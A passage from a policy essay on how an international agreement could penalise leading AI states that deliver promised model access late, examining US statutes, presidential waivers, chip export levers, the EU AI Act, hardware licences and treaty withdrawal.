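American courts do not automatically enforce international agreements against companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a treaty becomes enforceable domestic law only if it is written to take effect without further legislation or Congress passes a law to carry it out. Congress would therefore have to write the training limit into American law before the access deadline, name an agency to enforce it and set the penalties.

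Congress can also pass a law that overrides an international restriction. In the 1960s the UN Security Council, with American support, banned imports from Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which reopened the American market to Rhodesian chrome. A federal appeals court accepted in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that Congress could do this, even though the law put the United States in breach of its UN obligations. The exception lasted until 1977.

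So even if a Security Council resolution contained a snapback clause, which the United States could not repeal alone, Congress could still protect American developers at home. Two American laws with automatic penalties show how this might happen. Congress eased the first, and a president waived most of the second before it took effect.

### The automatic budget cuts of 2011

The Budget Control Act became law on 2 August 2011, during a fight over the federal debt. It capped part of federal spending and set up a committee of senators and representatives to find more savings. The committee's target was at least $1.5 trillion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin at the start of 2013. Half would come from defence and half from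 other programmes, so both parties had something to lose. The Service, which advises Congress, presumed that the threat was meant to encourage agreement.

The threat did not produce an agreement. On 21 November 2011 the committee's leaders announced that they had failed, and the cuts were due without any further vote. The law assumed that 18 per cent of the savings would come from lower interest payments and spread the rest over nine years:

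$1.2 trillion × 0.82 ÷ 9 ≈ $109 billion a year.

Congress then changed the penalty five times.

| Law | Signed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| American Taxpayer Relief Act of 2012 | 2 January 2013 | Delayed the first cuts by two months and reduced them by $24 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2013 | 26 December 2013 | Raised the spending limits for 2014 and 2015 by about $63 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2015 | 2 November 2015 | Raised the limits for 2016 and 2017 by about $80 billion |
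| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2018 | 9 February 2018 | Raised the limits for 2018 and 2019 by about $296 billion |
| Bipartisan Budget Act of 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Raised the limits for 2020 and 2021 by about $324 billion |

The trigger worked at first. On 1 March 2013 the government cancelled about $85 billion of spending, a cut that few people in either party had wanted. But Congress then raised the limits for every remaining year that the original law covered, from 2014 onwards, by about $763 billion in total. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Impact of Automatic Budget Enforcement Procedures* had projected that the Act would reduce deficits by at least $2.1 trillion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second includes interest, but Congress clearly reversed a large part of the savings it had promised.

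Congress kept part of the mechanism. It repeatedly extended the automatic cuts to Medicare and some other programmes beyond 2021, partly because the extensions counted as savings that could offset new spending.

An automatic limit on AI training would face the same Congress, lobbied by some of the world's richest companies. The most worrying change to the budget cuts for Kenya is the first, in which Congress postponed them for 58 days on the day they were due. The restriction in the Kenyan example lasts 68 days, so a similar postponement would cancel most of it.

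### The Graham Act waiver

Congress had to pass new laws to ease the budget cuts, but in October 2026 President Trump stopped a set of automatic penalties with only his signature, because the law that created them allowed it.

The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act passed the Senate by 86 to 11 and the House by 262 to 159, and Trump signed it on 18 September, according to IANS's *Six days to Graham deadline, no public notice to Congress* (2026). The administration had supported the bill in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) of 28 July. Within 30 days of signing, the president "shall" raise tariffs on Russian goods and on goods from certain countries that buy Russian oil and gas or help Russia evade oil sanctions. The Act also required sanctions on Russian officials and banks.

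On 16 October, two days before the deadline, Trump signed an order waiving the new measures. Raufoglu's *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* reports that the order covered nearly all of the law's substantive sanctions, tariffs and restrictions. Older sanctions on Russia stayed in place, but ABC News' *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026) reports that the order also set aside provisions that had barred the president from removing those older sanctions.

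The law had two ways out, one far easier than the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Tariff Authorities in the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* (2026) describes both as they appeared in the version the Senate passed.

| | Waiver (section 115) | Termination of measures against Russia (section 117) |
|---|---|---|
| What the president must certify | That the waiver is in the national interest | That Russia has signed a peace agreement Ukraine accepts, and has stopped fighting |
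| What else Congress receives | A report explaining the reasons | A period of 30 days in which to pass a law against the termination |
| When it takes effect | Once Congress has the certification and report | After the 30 days, if Congress has not stopped it |

A president who wants to avoid the penalties will choose the waiver. Termination was harder, but its rules also favoured the president. Under the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) as introduced, a resolution against a termination needed the support of three-fifths of all senators, and the president could then veto it.

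The tariffs also had no minimum rate. The law allowed "up to 500 percent" on Russian goods, so a president could apparently have complied by imposing a very low tariff. An AI law that fined developers "up to" a billion dollars would have the same weakness.

Some reports suggested that the administration had also missed a deadline. Under section 113(g), the president must send Congress a written justification at least ten days before imposing tariffs on countries that trade with Russia, so tariffs starting on 18 October required one by about 8 October. On 12 October, IANS found no public justification, but noted that the administration might have sent one privately, since the law requires delivery to six committees but not publication. On 11 October, seven senators had accused the administration of failing to submit an explanation "as required by statute", but their complaint was about a decision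 to allow imports of Russian diesel, and they did not say which requirement they meant.

The official documents do not establish that the administration missed a deadline. The government must justify a tariff before imposing it, and it imposed none, so the justification probably never fell due. The White House's order, *Implementing the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), went online on the evening of 16 October, Washington time, before the 30 days ran out. EconoTimes' *Trump Waives New Russia Duties, Sanctions and Restrictions Under September Law* (2026) reports that, according to the order, Congress had received the certification and report required for a waiver. On this evidence, the administration followed the procedure and could waive the penalties without breaking the law, which is a bigger problem for anyone drafting an AI clause than a missed deadline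 would have been.

The waiver infuriated members of both parties, but PBS News' *Trump's decision to waive Russian sanctions outrages Congress* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to respond quickly. Raufoglu's *US Congress Urged To Tighten Russia Sanctions, Speed Military Aid* reports that Ukrainian advocacy groups later urged the outgoing Congress to make sanctions harder to ease.

### A law without a waiver

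Leaving out the waiver, or allowing one only with Kenya's written consent, would help, but a president can still decline to enforce a law.

In 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar American app stores from carrying TikTok starting on 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold it. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, under strict conditions. The Supreme Court upheld the ban two days before it began. On 20 January Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days, and he renewed the instruction several times that year.

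The ban still had some effect. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until mid-February, after the Justice Department had given them assurances. The penalty was up to $5,000 for each user, and a later administration might have tried to collect it. An AI developer's lawyers might be just as nervous about continuing an illegal training run, even if the president had promised to ignore it.

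Congress could reduce the president's control further by letting others sue to enforce the limit. For example, the law could allow Kenya, or a rival developer that had stopped its own training, to ask a judge for an order against a company that kept training. A judge could act within days in an urgent case. But Congress could still repeal this right, and American judges might hesitate to rule on a dispute between two governments.

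### Chips and chipmaking machines

Other governments could restrict American developers without US consent, because those developers depend on foreign factories. Which government should act depends on how quickly the restriction has to affect them.

Taiwan and South Korea could make the restriction take effect faster. Taiwan has TSMC's chip factories, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. If either government stopped these exports, new American data centres would run short of chips within months, once suppliers had used up their stocks.

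Dutch restrictions would take effect more slowly. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from delivering new lithography machines, chip factories could keep using their old ones, and AI developers might not notice for years. A ban on servicing the installed machines would affect them sooner. But many of the machines that make chips for American developers are in Taiwan, and they also make chips for phones, cars and Chinese or European customers. The Netherlands could hardly punish OpenAI in this way without also harming much of the electronics industry.

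Neither lever takes away the chips a developer already has. Suppose a company normally doubles its computing capacity every year. If deliveries stop for *m* months and then resume at the old pace, the company will have

2^(−m/12)

of the capacity it would otherwise have had. A two-month halt leaves it with 89 per cent, a six-month halt with 71 per cent and a two-year halt with 25 per cent. The company could carry on with its current training run throughout. Chip controls therefore cannot enforce the sample clause, which requires training runs to stop on a particular night. They could support a longer restriction, or replace it if the home government refused to enforce its own limit.

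The United States could also retaliate through the same supply chain. ASML's most advanced machines use light sources that it makes in San Diego, and chip designers everywhere rely on American software. Taiwan also depends on the United States for weapons, so its government would have to be very sure of its position before cutting off American companies in a dispute over computing capacity in Nairobi.

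The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose avoids this problem because its sanctions, visa bans, and controls on chips and chipmaking inputs would mainly target countries outside the agreement. A reversed snapback would have to apply the same controls to one of the leaders, which requires suppliers willing to offend it.

### The European market

The European Commission can restrict sales in the EU, a market every leading developer wants. Its powers under the EU AI Act over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2026.

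Under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €40 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

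These powers suit a snapback clause in some ways. The Commission can use them against an American company without the US government's agreement, and it already has staff for the work. A withdrawal order could stop sales in all 27 member states. But an order would probably take months, because the Commission normally has to gather evidence and hear the company first. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. A two-month delay in Kenya could be over before the Commission had finished preparing its case.

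The more basic obstacle is the law's purpose. The Act requires developers to document their models, respect copyright and, for the most capable models, assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not require them to share a model with anyone. The evaluation power exists to check compliance with these duties and to investigate systemic risks. If the Commission withdrew an American model because Kenya's access was late, the developer could argue that the Commission had misused its powers, a ground on which EU courts annul decisions, and would very likely win.

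The Act would not help even if Europe itself were waiting for access. No European bank could use Mythos in June 2026, but the Act covers the safety of models on the European market and gives nobody a right to a model that is not on that market.

If a developer that missed an access deadline had also breached the AI Act, however, for example by failing to report a serious incident, the Commission could lawfully act on the breach and might be less lenient. But it would need evidence of the breach that did not depend on the Kenyan complaint, and a pattern of such coincidences would damage the credibility of European safety enforcement.

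A withdrawal, like any ban on sales, would also hurt local customers, and it would slow training only indirectly, through lost income. The Commission might therefore prefer a fine.

### Chips that need a renewed licence

All of these levers require a government to intervene after the restriction falls due. Another approach would build the restriction into the chips, which would lose some of their abilities unless several parties kept renewing their permission.

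Drawing on Aarne and Petrie (2025) and Scher and Thiergart (2025), Finke describes a favourable scenario for AI agreements in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any member could halt another's AI development by withholding the key it holds. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses chips that apply agreed rules automatically and accept rule changes only through digitally signed updates. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

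Neither paper proposes using the keys to enforce access deadlines. Applied to the Kenyan example, a simple version might work like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a small secure processor into each AI chip. It can recognise the signatures of seven governments or agencies.
2. The chip receives a licence that permits large training runs for 30 days.
3. Before the 30 days are over, the seven parties decide whether to sign a new licence. The chip accepts it if at least five have signed.
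4. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops taking part in large training runs. It can still run existing models, so hospitals and businesses keep their services.
5. When Kenya's access arrives, the parties sign again and the chip returns to normal.

This is a snapback clause built into hardware. The American government could not waive the restriction by itself, because other signatures would also be needed. Training would stop without inspectors having to enter a data centre, so a government could not delay the restriction by refusing to appoint them, as Russia and China did with the UN's experts on Iran.

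If a licence needs *k* signatures out of *n*, any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop the chips by refusing to sign. With five out of seven, that takes three parties. With seven out of seven, China alone could shut down American training indefinitely, which would give it a reverse veto over hardware.

A demand for unanimity would also cause accidents. Suppose each party has a 2 per cent chance of failing to sign in a given month, because of a strike or a computer fault, and the failures are independent. If all seven must sign, the chance of an accidental shutdown is

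1 − 0.98^7 ≈ 13 per cent a month.

If five signatures are enough, three parties would have to fail in the same month, and the chance falls to less than one in 3,000.

The length of the licence determines how quickly the restriction takes effect. If the parties renewed a 30-day licence on 1 May 2029, training on American chips could continue until 31 May, almost four weeks after the exemption ended. The parties could solve this by issuing shorter licences once Kenya's notice arrived, with the last one expiring on 4 May. They could also sign the licences well in advance and leave them with the official who keeps the delivery register, who would release them whenever the register showed that access was on time. That would give the parties fewer chances to bargain over renewals.

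This scheme is not yet ready to rely on. Scher and colleagues say their coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant controls on chips, and they would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart also accept that many ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, and suggest that physical inspections could often replace them. Some components already exist. Digital signatures are widely used, and some AI chips can prove to a remote computer which software they have loaded. The difficult part is building a version that rival governments would trust with their most valuable computers.

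That trust would be hard to earn. A flaw in the secure processor, or the theft of several keys, might let an attacker disable a large share of a country's AI development at once. Military planners would want to exempt their own chips, and other members would then wonder what those chips were being used for.

The licences would also cover only chips that contained the secure processor. If manufacturers started fitting it in 2028, most of the chips in use at the 2029 access deadline would probably be older ones without it. Inspectors would still have to monitor these until they wore out or became obsolete. The American government could also stop the scheme at the start by refusing to let Nvidia, which is subject to American law, take part. It would lose much of that control once the chips were in place.

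### Which levers are already lawful

A government can take some measures against a developer that misses an access deadline without needing permission. Kenya, for example, could immediately stop buying the developer's services for its own ministries, subject to its contracts and procurement rules. But the more powerful measures interfere with private trade, and governments generally need a legal basis for that.

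| Lever | What current law allows | What a missed access promise would require |
|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | Choosing other suppliers, within procurement rules | Often nothing new |
| Limit on training in the United States | No general cap that officials could enforce | An act of Congress |
| Dutch controls on chipmaking machines | Refusing licences for listed goods, taking account of security, foreign policy and international commitments | Possibly no new statute, but a binding access agreement would make a refusal much easier to defend |
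| EU AI Act | Action against breaches of the Act and systemic risks | An amendment or a separate EU law |
| Chips with shared keys | Voluntary use by manufacturers and buyers | An agreement on who holds the keys, and national laws requiring the chips |

One other EU law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, might apply. In force since December 2023, it allows restrictions on trade, services and public contracts when a foreign government uses trade or investment measures to pressure the EU or a member state into changing a policy. A late delivery alone would not qualify, but the EU would have a much better case if Washington withheld promised models until Europe dropped a digital tax.

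International law also limits what governments can do to each other. WTO rules generally forbid export bans, with exceptions that include national security. A state harmed by another's breach may take *countermeasures*, temporarily not performing some of its own obligations towards that state to make it comply. According to the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), it must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, and its response must be proportionate. Countermeasures are allowed only in response to a breach of a legal obligation, so a promise in a communiqué would not be enough. The drafters would have to make the access promise legally binding, whereas the participants in the Iran deal arguably never made their commitments binding.

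The state injured by a late delivery is usually not the one that can put pressure on the developer. Kenya is waiting for computing capacity, but the Netherlands has the lithography machines. The Commission's articles leave open whether an uninjured state can take countermeasures on another's behalf. An access agreement should settle this by stating that late delivery to one member is a breach towards all of them, and by listing what each may do in response.

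Even that solution is awkward for Taiwan, which is a member of the WTO but not of the UN, and China would object to its signing a treaty as a state. The most important chip manufacturer in the world might therefore be outside the agreement that was supposed to withhold its exports as a penalty. Taiwan could pass a matching law, but the treaty's members could not hold Taiwan to that law in the way they could hold each other to the treaty.

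A Security Council resolution would solve part of the legal problem, because WTO rules exempt actions governments take under the UN Charter to maintain peace and security. But the Council would first have to treat missed deadlines for AI access as a matter of peace and security, and any permanent member could veto the resolution.

Whichever levers the drafters choose, the national laws need to be in place before the access deadline, because governments will find it much harder to pass them during a dispute with the United States or China. The Iran deal is a useful model. Its main obligations began some time after it took effect, and the parties used the interval to prepare. An AI agreement could delay the restricted side's obligations in the same way. Kenya would not have to accept limits on its own development until Congress had passed the training limit without a waiver and the governments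 with outside levers had authorised their officials to use them.

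## Whether the threat would make delay costly

Even with every law in place, a home government might decide that a late delivery is worth the penalty. Its choice depends on what it gains by waiting and how much harm it expects from the restriction.

### When delay pays

Suppose each month of delay is worth *g* to the American government. If the restriction takes hold, the government loses *L*. The chance that someone triggers the clause is *p*, and the chance that the restriction then takes hold is *q*. The expected loss is *p* × *q* × *L*, so delay pays once it lasts longer than

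*p* × *q* × *L* ÷ *g* months.

The figures in this table are invented, with money in billions of dollars.

| | Harsh penalty | Mild penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from each month of delay (*g*) | 2 | 2 |
| Loss if the restriction takes hold (*L*) | 60 | 20 |
| Chance that someone triggers the clause (*p*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the restriction then takes hold (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Expected loss | 9 | 14.4 |
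| Delay pays after | 4.5 months | 7.2 months |

The mild penalty deters longer delays because it is almost five times as likely to take effect as the harsh one (72 per cent against 15 per cent) and still a third as large. The harsh penalty would have to rise to $96 billion to match it. But raising it could also make it less likely to take effect, since Kenya might be more afraid to complain and Congress more eager to step in. Doubling the penalty would add no deterrence if it also halved the chance that anyone applied it.

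This result depends on the invented figures, and governments don't always weigh losses by their probability. A cabinet might worry more about a small chance of losing $60 billion than a large chance of losing $20 billion, especially if the $60 billion loss would let China overtake American developers.

The gain of $2 billion a month also needs explaining. At the prices quoted earlier, Kenya's whole monthly allowance of tokens would sell for $160,000. The American government would hardly risk a training ban to save that amount. A gain in the billions would have to come from other benefits, such as keeping a model's most sensitive abilities at home or using access as leverage over dozens of countries. Where withholding a delivery brings no such benefit, a small penalty should be enough.

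A single fixed penalty also gives the American government no further reason to hurry once it has been late for 7.2 months. Under the sample clause, the restriction lasts until shortly after the access arrives, so each extra month of delay adds to the cost. If the restriction costs *c* a month, another month of delay pays only when *g* is greater than *p* × *q* × *c*. To remove the gain, the restriction would have to cost $2.8 billion a month with the mild penalty's probabilities, or $13.3 billion a month with the harsh penalty's.

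However, the sample clause has no penalty for the first two months of delay. The United States could deliver on 4 May, 64 days late, keep the exemption and gain about $4 billion from the delay. The simplest solution is to set the official deadline two months before Kenya needs the access.

### Penalties that lose their value

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study the related problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that if AI brings rapid economic growth, a penalty that seems enormous today could become trivial. In the example, if the monthly gain from delay doubled to $4 billion while the mild penalty stayed the same, delay would become profitable after 3.6 months instead of 7.2. A limit on training should keep its deterrent effect better than a fixed fine, because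 the cost of stopping rises with the value of the models a company could have trained.

An expensive gesture at the start would not help much. A government that planned to break its promise would make the same gesture if it gained enough by appearing trustworthy, and once it had spent the money, it would have no more reason to keep its word than before. For the same reason, a large American grant to Kenya at the signing would not make later deliveries more punctual.

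A deposit is different because the government gets it back only if it keeps the promise. Patell and Guest consider deposits among the more promising options, although governments have little experience with them. If access were late, a neutral bank would already hold the money, so *q* could be close to 1. A deposit of $16 billion with a 90 per cent chance of a complaint would give the same expected loss as the mild penalty in the table.

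### When the penalty hurts the states waiting for access

The formula counts only the home government's losses, but the restriction would also hurt recipients. Under the sample clause, Kenya would keep the access it already has but would wait longer for the new models it has been promised. Every other recipient would wait longer too. If the United States owed access to 30 countries and was late only with Kenya, the other 29 would have a reason to talk Kenya out of complaining, and any of them on the council would have a reason to vote for continuing the exemption.

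The drafters could compensate Kenya from a deposit, which would make Kenya more willing to complain. But if Kenya received more from the deposit than the access was worth, it might hope for late delivery. Compensation should therefore cover roughly what Kenya loses by waiting, and any remaining penalty should go elsewhere.

The E3 faced a version of this problem in 2025. They wanted inspectors back at Iran's nuclear sites, and triggering the snapback could have made that less likely. Davenport reported that Iran's foreign minister suggested on the day of the notification that the move might reverse progress with the IAEA. Iran had also threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one member of its parliament claimed that parliament needed "only 24 hours" to approve the steps. Davenport warned in an interview with Just Security that the E3's attempt to gain leverage could backfire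 by provoking Iran to retaliate and by encouraging other states to ignore the sanctions.

### Why the E3 waited

After their formal complaint, the E3 waited more than five years to trigger the snapback, until the clause was weeks from expiring. They may have thought the penalty too severe to use. The snapback had no milder version and would end what remained of a deal they had spent years trying to save.

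The E3 may also have had other reasons to wait. According to the American advocacy group J Street, they initially held back because the United States, not Iran, had left the deal first. They also hoped to use the threat to bring Iran back into compliance or get a new agreement. *The risks of the draw* (2025), from the European think tank ECFR, likewise says they had long considered how best to use the clause as leverage. That would be a reason to keep the threat in reserve, since they could carry it out only once. Russia's coming presidency of the Council, which The National (2025) also cites, helps explain why they acted in August but not why they had waited five years.

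The E3 did eventually use the penalty, so its severity can't be the whole explanation. They acted when their right to use it was about to expire. An AI agreement that relies on complaints by states could create the same pressure by making each right to complain expire, for example, 90 days after the missed deadline. Kenya would then have 90 days to bargain, and the American government would know that Kenya had to decide whether to complain within that time.

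The E3's experience also suggests that a complaining state may fear the wrong kind of retaliation. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought Iran's threat to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be a bluff, since Iran had already restricted inspections so much that leaving might change little in practice. On 23 November 2026, almost 14 months after the E3 considered the sanctions restored, Iran's foreign ministry said the country had not decided to leave, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. But inspectors still could not verify Iran's enriched uranium, so the E3 had not got what they most wanted.

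### States that would prefer a late delivery

Some states may want the restriction more than the access. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent. A government that believed this might value a two-month halt in American training far more than its own allowance of tokens. If a rival such as China expected to gain billions from the halt, it could offer Kenya many times the value of Kenya's promised access in return for a false complaint.

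Aarne and Petrie openly discuss the same kind of pressure. They think that states' power to disable each other's AI chips, even if rarely used, would give lagging states leverage to make leading states slow down or share their technology. Those two aims conflict in a reversed snapback, because the clause is meant to produce sharing, but a state that wants a slowdown gets it only when the sharing fails.

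False complaints also weaken the deterrent. Suppose there is a probability *f* that the restriction takes hold even though the United States delivered on time. Being late then adds only the difference between the two risks, and delay pays after

(*p* × *q* − *f*) × *L* ÷ *g* months.

With the mild penalty and an invented *f* of 0.3, the result falls from 7.2 months to 4.2 months. If *f* rises to 0.72, a punctual government is as likely to suffer the restriction as a late one, so the clause gives governments no reason to be on time.

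Certificates of delivery would make a false complaint harder to sustain. The agreement could also penalise states that knowingly send false notices, for example by suspending their right to complain for two years. The penalty should not apply to honest mistakes, because weak states would then stay silent for fear of being wrong.

### Leaving before the restriction takes hold

A home government could also leave the agreement. Opinio Juris' *In Praise of Treaty Denunciations* (2005) quotes the law professor Laurence Helfer's observation that treaty exit clauses do not require other states' consent and that a state can often leave simply by giving notice. Leaving could therefore prevent the restriction if the notice period ends before the restriction begins.

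The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. (Finke's survey of treaties gives six, apparently by mistake.) The Iran snapback took at least 65 days from the first complaint and 30 from the notification to the Council. A state that responded to a complaint by giving three months' notice would therefore still be a member when the penalty took effect. The AI proposals set longer notice periods, such as six months in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

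In the Kenyan example, the exemption ends at midnight on 4 May 2029. The table applies each notice period to that date, assuming the access still has not arrived when the United States leaves.

| Notice period | Last day to give notice and escape the restriction | Length of the restriction if notice comes on 5 March, when Kenya complains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | 4 February 2029 | About 1 month |
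| 4 months (Finke) | 4 January 2029 | About 2 months |
| 6 months (2023 draft treaty) | 4 November 2028 | About 4 months |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues) | 4 May 2028 | About 10 months |

Under any of these rules, a government that waits for the complaint before giving notice will be too late to avoid the restriction. But the American government will probably know before Kenya does that a delivery is going to be late. Under Finke's rule, it could give notice on 4 January, 56 days before the access deadline, and leave the agreement as the restriction began. With a twelve-month notice period, it would have to give notice 301 days before the deadline, when it might not yet know which deliveries would be late.

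The drafters could prevent an early escape by making notice of withdrawal a trigger too. If the United States announced its departure while it still owed access, its developers' exemption would end 60 days later. The drafters could also keep a state in the agreement until it has settled any open complaint. Finke describes a similar rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which keeps a state bound if it is fighting a war when its notice period ends, until the war is over. No state with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and a leading AI state might be just as unwilling to sign an agreement it could not leave during a dispute.

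Leaving the agreement would not cancel the breach. Helfer explains in *Exiting Custom* that a departing state remains responsible for violations that occurred before its exit took effect. Some investment treaties go further, with "survival clauses" that protect existing investors for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends, as Helfer (2019) notes in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. An AI agreement could similarly protect computing capacity that Kenya had already been promised. Kenya would then have a legal claim after the Americans left, but it could no longer use a training limit to enforce that claim.

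Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, a study of the treaties registered with the UN, argues that withdrawal also damages relations with a treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. The United States would need many of the other members for trade, chip supplies and military bases. Still, it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because the treaty prevented it from building missile defences it wanted. Patell and Guest also warn that a state with a large enough lead in AI might no longer care much what other states think of it.

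The length of the notice period matters for safety as well as enforcement. Finke chose four months by imagining that a country outside the agreement had obtained enough chips for a large training run and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead, but a member that had to wait a year could fall behind. However, Helfer cites research by Barbara Koremenos showing that treaties are more likely to have long notice periods when they must deal with enforcement problems, and late access is an enforcement problem.

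An AI agreement could let a member leave on four months' notice if most of the other members agreed that an outsider was catching up, and on a year's notice otherwise. Governments dislike asking other states for permission, but they would need it only for the faster exit.

A long notice period can also outlast the government that wants to leave. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change, but the agreement's rules kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election. The next president rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. But staying in put little burden on the Trump administration, because the agreement has no penalty like a ban on AI training. If such a penalty were about to begin, a president might ignore the notice period.

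### Why leading states might refuse

Leading states have good reasons never to accept a reversed snapback. Unlike Iran, the United States and China have no existing restriction to escape. By accepting, they would create one in exchange for promises of restraint from countries that mostly cannot afford a frontier training run anyway.

They would also be giving a rival a way to interrupt their most important research. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. American developers could therefore lose more than a third of their lead during the 68-day restriction in the Kenyan example, although they could use part of the time for research that needs less computation. No president would want to explain that a late delivery to Nairobi had caused that loss, especially during a military crisis with China.

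Leading states show little sign of accepting even a stronger bargain. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to prevent human extinction that would bind both the United States and China, but they concede that the political will for it does not exist and that it would give up the American lead. If the two governments will not limit AI training to protect their own populations, they are unlikely to do so to guarantee other countries' access.

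The need for consent also limits the size of the penalty. A leading state might accept a penalty of $1 billion, but if it gained $2 billion from each month of delay, it would profit from any delay longer than about two weeks, even after paying the penalty.

### What they could get in return

Other countries' restraint is sometimes valuable. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. To make a limit last, the two leaders would therefore need other governments to join. A rich chip importer such as the United Arab Emirates could ask for guaranteed access before giving up its own training plans, and a snapback clause might persuade it to sign. Galbraith makes a similar argument about hesitant states in the Security Council.

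This argument works only if the leaders want a limit. If they would rather race, neither has much reason to give anything up in return for anyone's restraint. The argument also implies that the Emirates would have far more bargaining power than Kenya. Kenya would benefit only if the stronger and weaker states negotiated as a group, or if the leaders wanted nearly every country to join so that developers had nowhere to move.

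The clause may cost less than it appears to for a government that intends to keep its promises. A government that delivers on time risks the penalty only if a false complaint succeeds, so its expected loss is the chance of that happening multiplied by the resulting loss (*f* × *L*). With the mild penalty of $20 billion and a 30 per cent chance that a false complaint succeeds, the expected loss is $6 billion. If good evidence rules reduce the chance to 2 per cent, it falls to $400 million. Strict proof of delivery would therefore help to win the leaders' consent as well as protect the deterrent.

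A government that planned to deliver late would expect to lose more by signing, so a refusal to sign might be evidence of that plan. A signature would be weaker evidence of good faith. If the other states' restraint is valuable enough, a leading state could sign, benefit from that restraint for a few years, and then accept the penalty or leave. Patell and Guest describe the same danger in their own case, where an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it was too strong to punish. Providing access in small instalments would reduce the danger, because the other members could find out whether the leader kept its word before they had given up as much.

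Rivalry is a reason to refuse the clause, but it could also help make it acceptable. If the same rule applied to China, Chinese developers would lose their exemption whenever their government was late, and American officials might value that. The risks would still be unequal. If the United States had promised access to 60 countries and China to 20, the Americans would have three times as many deadlines to miss. The two governments could agree on similar numbers of deliveries, or make each penalty proportional to the share of access that was late.

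Some officials will see any such promise as a concession. Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint about their own proposals by arguing that restraint can benefit the country that practises it. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even when this somewhat weakened its ability to win a nuclear war. An access guarantee could benefit the country that offers it commercially. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites a suggestion by Dennis and colleagues that sharing AI may appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. After the American government cut off foreign users in June 2026, a bank in Nairobi might pay more for a service that Washington would be penalised for withdrawing.

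A government might also want to bind its successors. Galbraith cites work by Steven Ratner on how domestic politics can lead officials to favour commitments that are hard to undo. An American administration that supported sharing could use the clause to make it harder for the next one to stop. The next administration could still leave the agreement, so the length of the notice period matters here too. Helfer, whom Galbraith also cites, observes that easy exits encourage states to join agreements and to accept stronger terms. A leading state would therefore be more willing to sign with four months' notice than with twelve, but the states waiting for access would have less reason to rely on its promise.
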